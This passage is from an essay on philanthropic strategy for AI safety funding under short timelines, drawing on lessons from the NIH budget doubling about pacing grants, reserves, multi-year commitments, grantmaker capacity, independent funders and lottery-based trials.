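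There is better evidence that organizations need time, whatever their budget. Carol N points out that a new group has to work out what to do and earn people's trust, and that donors need practice at giving away large sums. The essay *we need unhobbled donors*, by someone who works in the field, adds that policymakers want a track record, which can take years to build. It also reports that good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision. If only two years are left, six months is a quarter of the time.

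Some of these advocates would benefit if donors took their advice. For example, Carol N suggests giving $100 million to Manifund's own programme. But the precedents support the point about time, since even the COVID-19 vaccines relied on decades of earlier work.

Giving early therefore makes the most sense for things that take years to develop, such as new organizations, experienced grantmakers and people who can supervise. It makes less sense for things that money can buy quickly, such as computing power, which may also be more useful later, once AI can do more of the research.

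Another risk of waiting is that the money never leaves a donor-advised fund. These funds also limit what a donor can support. In a discussion of *reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, one donor regrets using such a fund because the best opportunities turned out not to be tax-deductible charities. Another participant replies that the donor might have noticed those opportunities sooner by trying to give the money away. Donors who want the tax deduction now could guard against delay by announcing a date by which they will empty the fund.

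*we need unhobbled donors* suggests that donors who can't yet sell their shares could borrow against future gifts or swap with another donor. In a swap, a donor with cash who planned to support global health gives to AI safety now, and the shareholder later gives the same amount to global health. A loan is riskier because the donor still owes the money if the shares fall.

### Saving and promising money

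Private donors don't face some of the rules that made the NIH doubling so disruptive. NIH had to spend each year's money by a deadline, and *Doubling Down* (Sampat, 2024) describes the pressure to get it "out the door". It recommends gradual, sustained increases instead. A donor with a windfall can spread it over several years, while Congress has to agree on a new budget every year.

Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a surcharge to each grant during a surge. The university would hold this money in reserve and use it to support researchers when funding levelled off. They concede that it is hard to predict how well this would work. In the example field, a 10% surcharge during the five-year doubling would build a reserve of 800 researcher-years. If funding then fell by a fifth, the reserve would cover the gap for two years. But the same money could have paid for 10% more research during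 the surge, and any left unspent at a deadline is wasted. A private donor can do the same by letting charities save part of each grant.

Freeman and Van Reenen also propose directing some of companies' R&D tax credits into a fund that supports basic research at a steady rate, which would require an act of Congress.

A donor can also promise several years of support and set the money aside at once. *we need unhobbled donors* notes that it is hard to assure founders of future support when a field has few funders, which makes starting an organization riskier. The Howard Hughes investigators who started in the 1990s on five-year terms produced more top papers than similar scientists on ordinary grants, although they also had more money. But a donor who commits money this way can make fewer grants at first. If a donor with $100 million a year switches from one-year grants to three-year grants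 paid upfront, the first year's money supports a third as many projects.

A donor whose wealth is in AI shares may be unable to keep a funding promise if the share price falls. In October 2026, Chen asked people with relevant experience how likely leading AI companies were to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026). One respondent cited an AI model's estimate of 10% and thought it was, if anything, too low. Another comment was that a crash might do less harm than it seems, because funding would be less valuable if AI had slowed down. But losing promised funding would still hurt a charity that had already hired people. Donors can protect their grantees by selling enough shares to cover a promise when they make it, though they would miss any later rise in price.

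The new money may also arrive less suddenly than the size of the pledges suggests. MacAskill told *The Sunday Times* that it would arrive "in a staggered way over the next year", according to *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026). That helps a little, but a junior researcher needs much more than a year to become a supervisor.

### Choosing whom to pay

Freeman and Van Reenen advise favouring younger researchers, partly because younger researchers have longer to use the skills they gain from a grant. A 30-year-old with 35 working years left can use new skills for three and a half times as long as a 55-year-old with ten. They also cite a 2005 study by Jones, who found that scientists and inventors made most major breakthroughs in their thirties and forties. NIH can give early-career scientists priority without action by Congress, as it did in 2026.

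The argument for favouring younger researchers is much weaker for AI safety if time is short. If AI replaces human researchers in five years, a 30-year-old and a 55-year-old both have five years to use what they learn. AI safety also has a greater shortage of experienced people than of beginners, so a donor in a hurry should probably favour people who can already supervise others.

Replacing trainees with permanent staff would reduce the number of people looking for jobs when a surge ends. But a postdoc costs about a quarter less than a staff scientist, so money for 100 postdocs pays for 75 staff scientists, who would each have to get a third more done to match them. Experience could make that possible, but Gomez Diaz and colleagues found in their simulation that total research fell when each grant supported fewer students.

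An AI safety donor can pay for permanent posts directly, while NIH has to work through universities that make their own hiring decisions. But the donor is limited by the small supply of experienced people, so an employer that wants permanent staff will often have to promote its best fellows and wait for them to improve.

### Deciding where the money goes

Freeman and Van Reenen also recommend more programme officers, the government equivalent of grantmakers, and say that NIH and the NSF had already begun to add them. This is probably the cheapest remedy for AI safety. Even if a grantmaker cost $500,000 a year including support staff, that would be about 1% of the $47 million that each of Coefficient Giving's technical investigators handled in 2025. Good grantmakers tend to be senior, so the greater loss is the other work they would have done. Training new grantmakers may slow grants at first,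 so a foundation should hire them before the new money arrives.

Having several independent funders protects a field from one donor's mistakes or change of mind. It also gives unusual projects more chances. If six funders judge a project separately and each has a 20% chance of backing it, there is a 74% chance that at least one will. Harmful projects get more chances too. If each of the six has a 5% chance of approving a harmful project, there is a 26% chance that at least one will. Funders can reduce that risk by sharing what they know about a project while still deciding separately.

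*we need unhobbled donors* warns that donors lose this independence when they pool their money or all take advice from the same people. Some platforms, including Manifund, instead give individual experts a budget to distribute, which can be quick because each expert decides alone. But charities may have to apply to more funders, and nobody has shown that small independent funders choose better projects. Congress has less room to spread decisions among several funders, because nearly all federal money for biomedical research goes through NIH.

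Sampat argues that funders should use growth to learn how to spend better. He writes that NIH's budget, adjusted for inflation, has grown 1,000-fold since the Second World War, while knowledge of how to spend it has increased very little. He suggests randomized trials of peer review, and says a possible model is a centre that tests new ways of paying for care in Medicare, the American public health insurance programme.

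A private funder could start such a trial in its next round of applications. A fellowship with 200 borderline applicants and 100 places left could fill those places by lottery, then compare the applicants who got in with those who didn't a few years later. A trial of that size could reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points in, for example, the share working in AI safety. Fellowships struggle to predict which applicants will do best, so choosing at random among the borderline cases would lose little. The lottery would not delay anyone, but the results would take years and would come too late to use if AI replaces human researchers in 2027.
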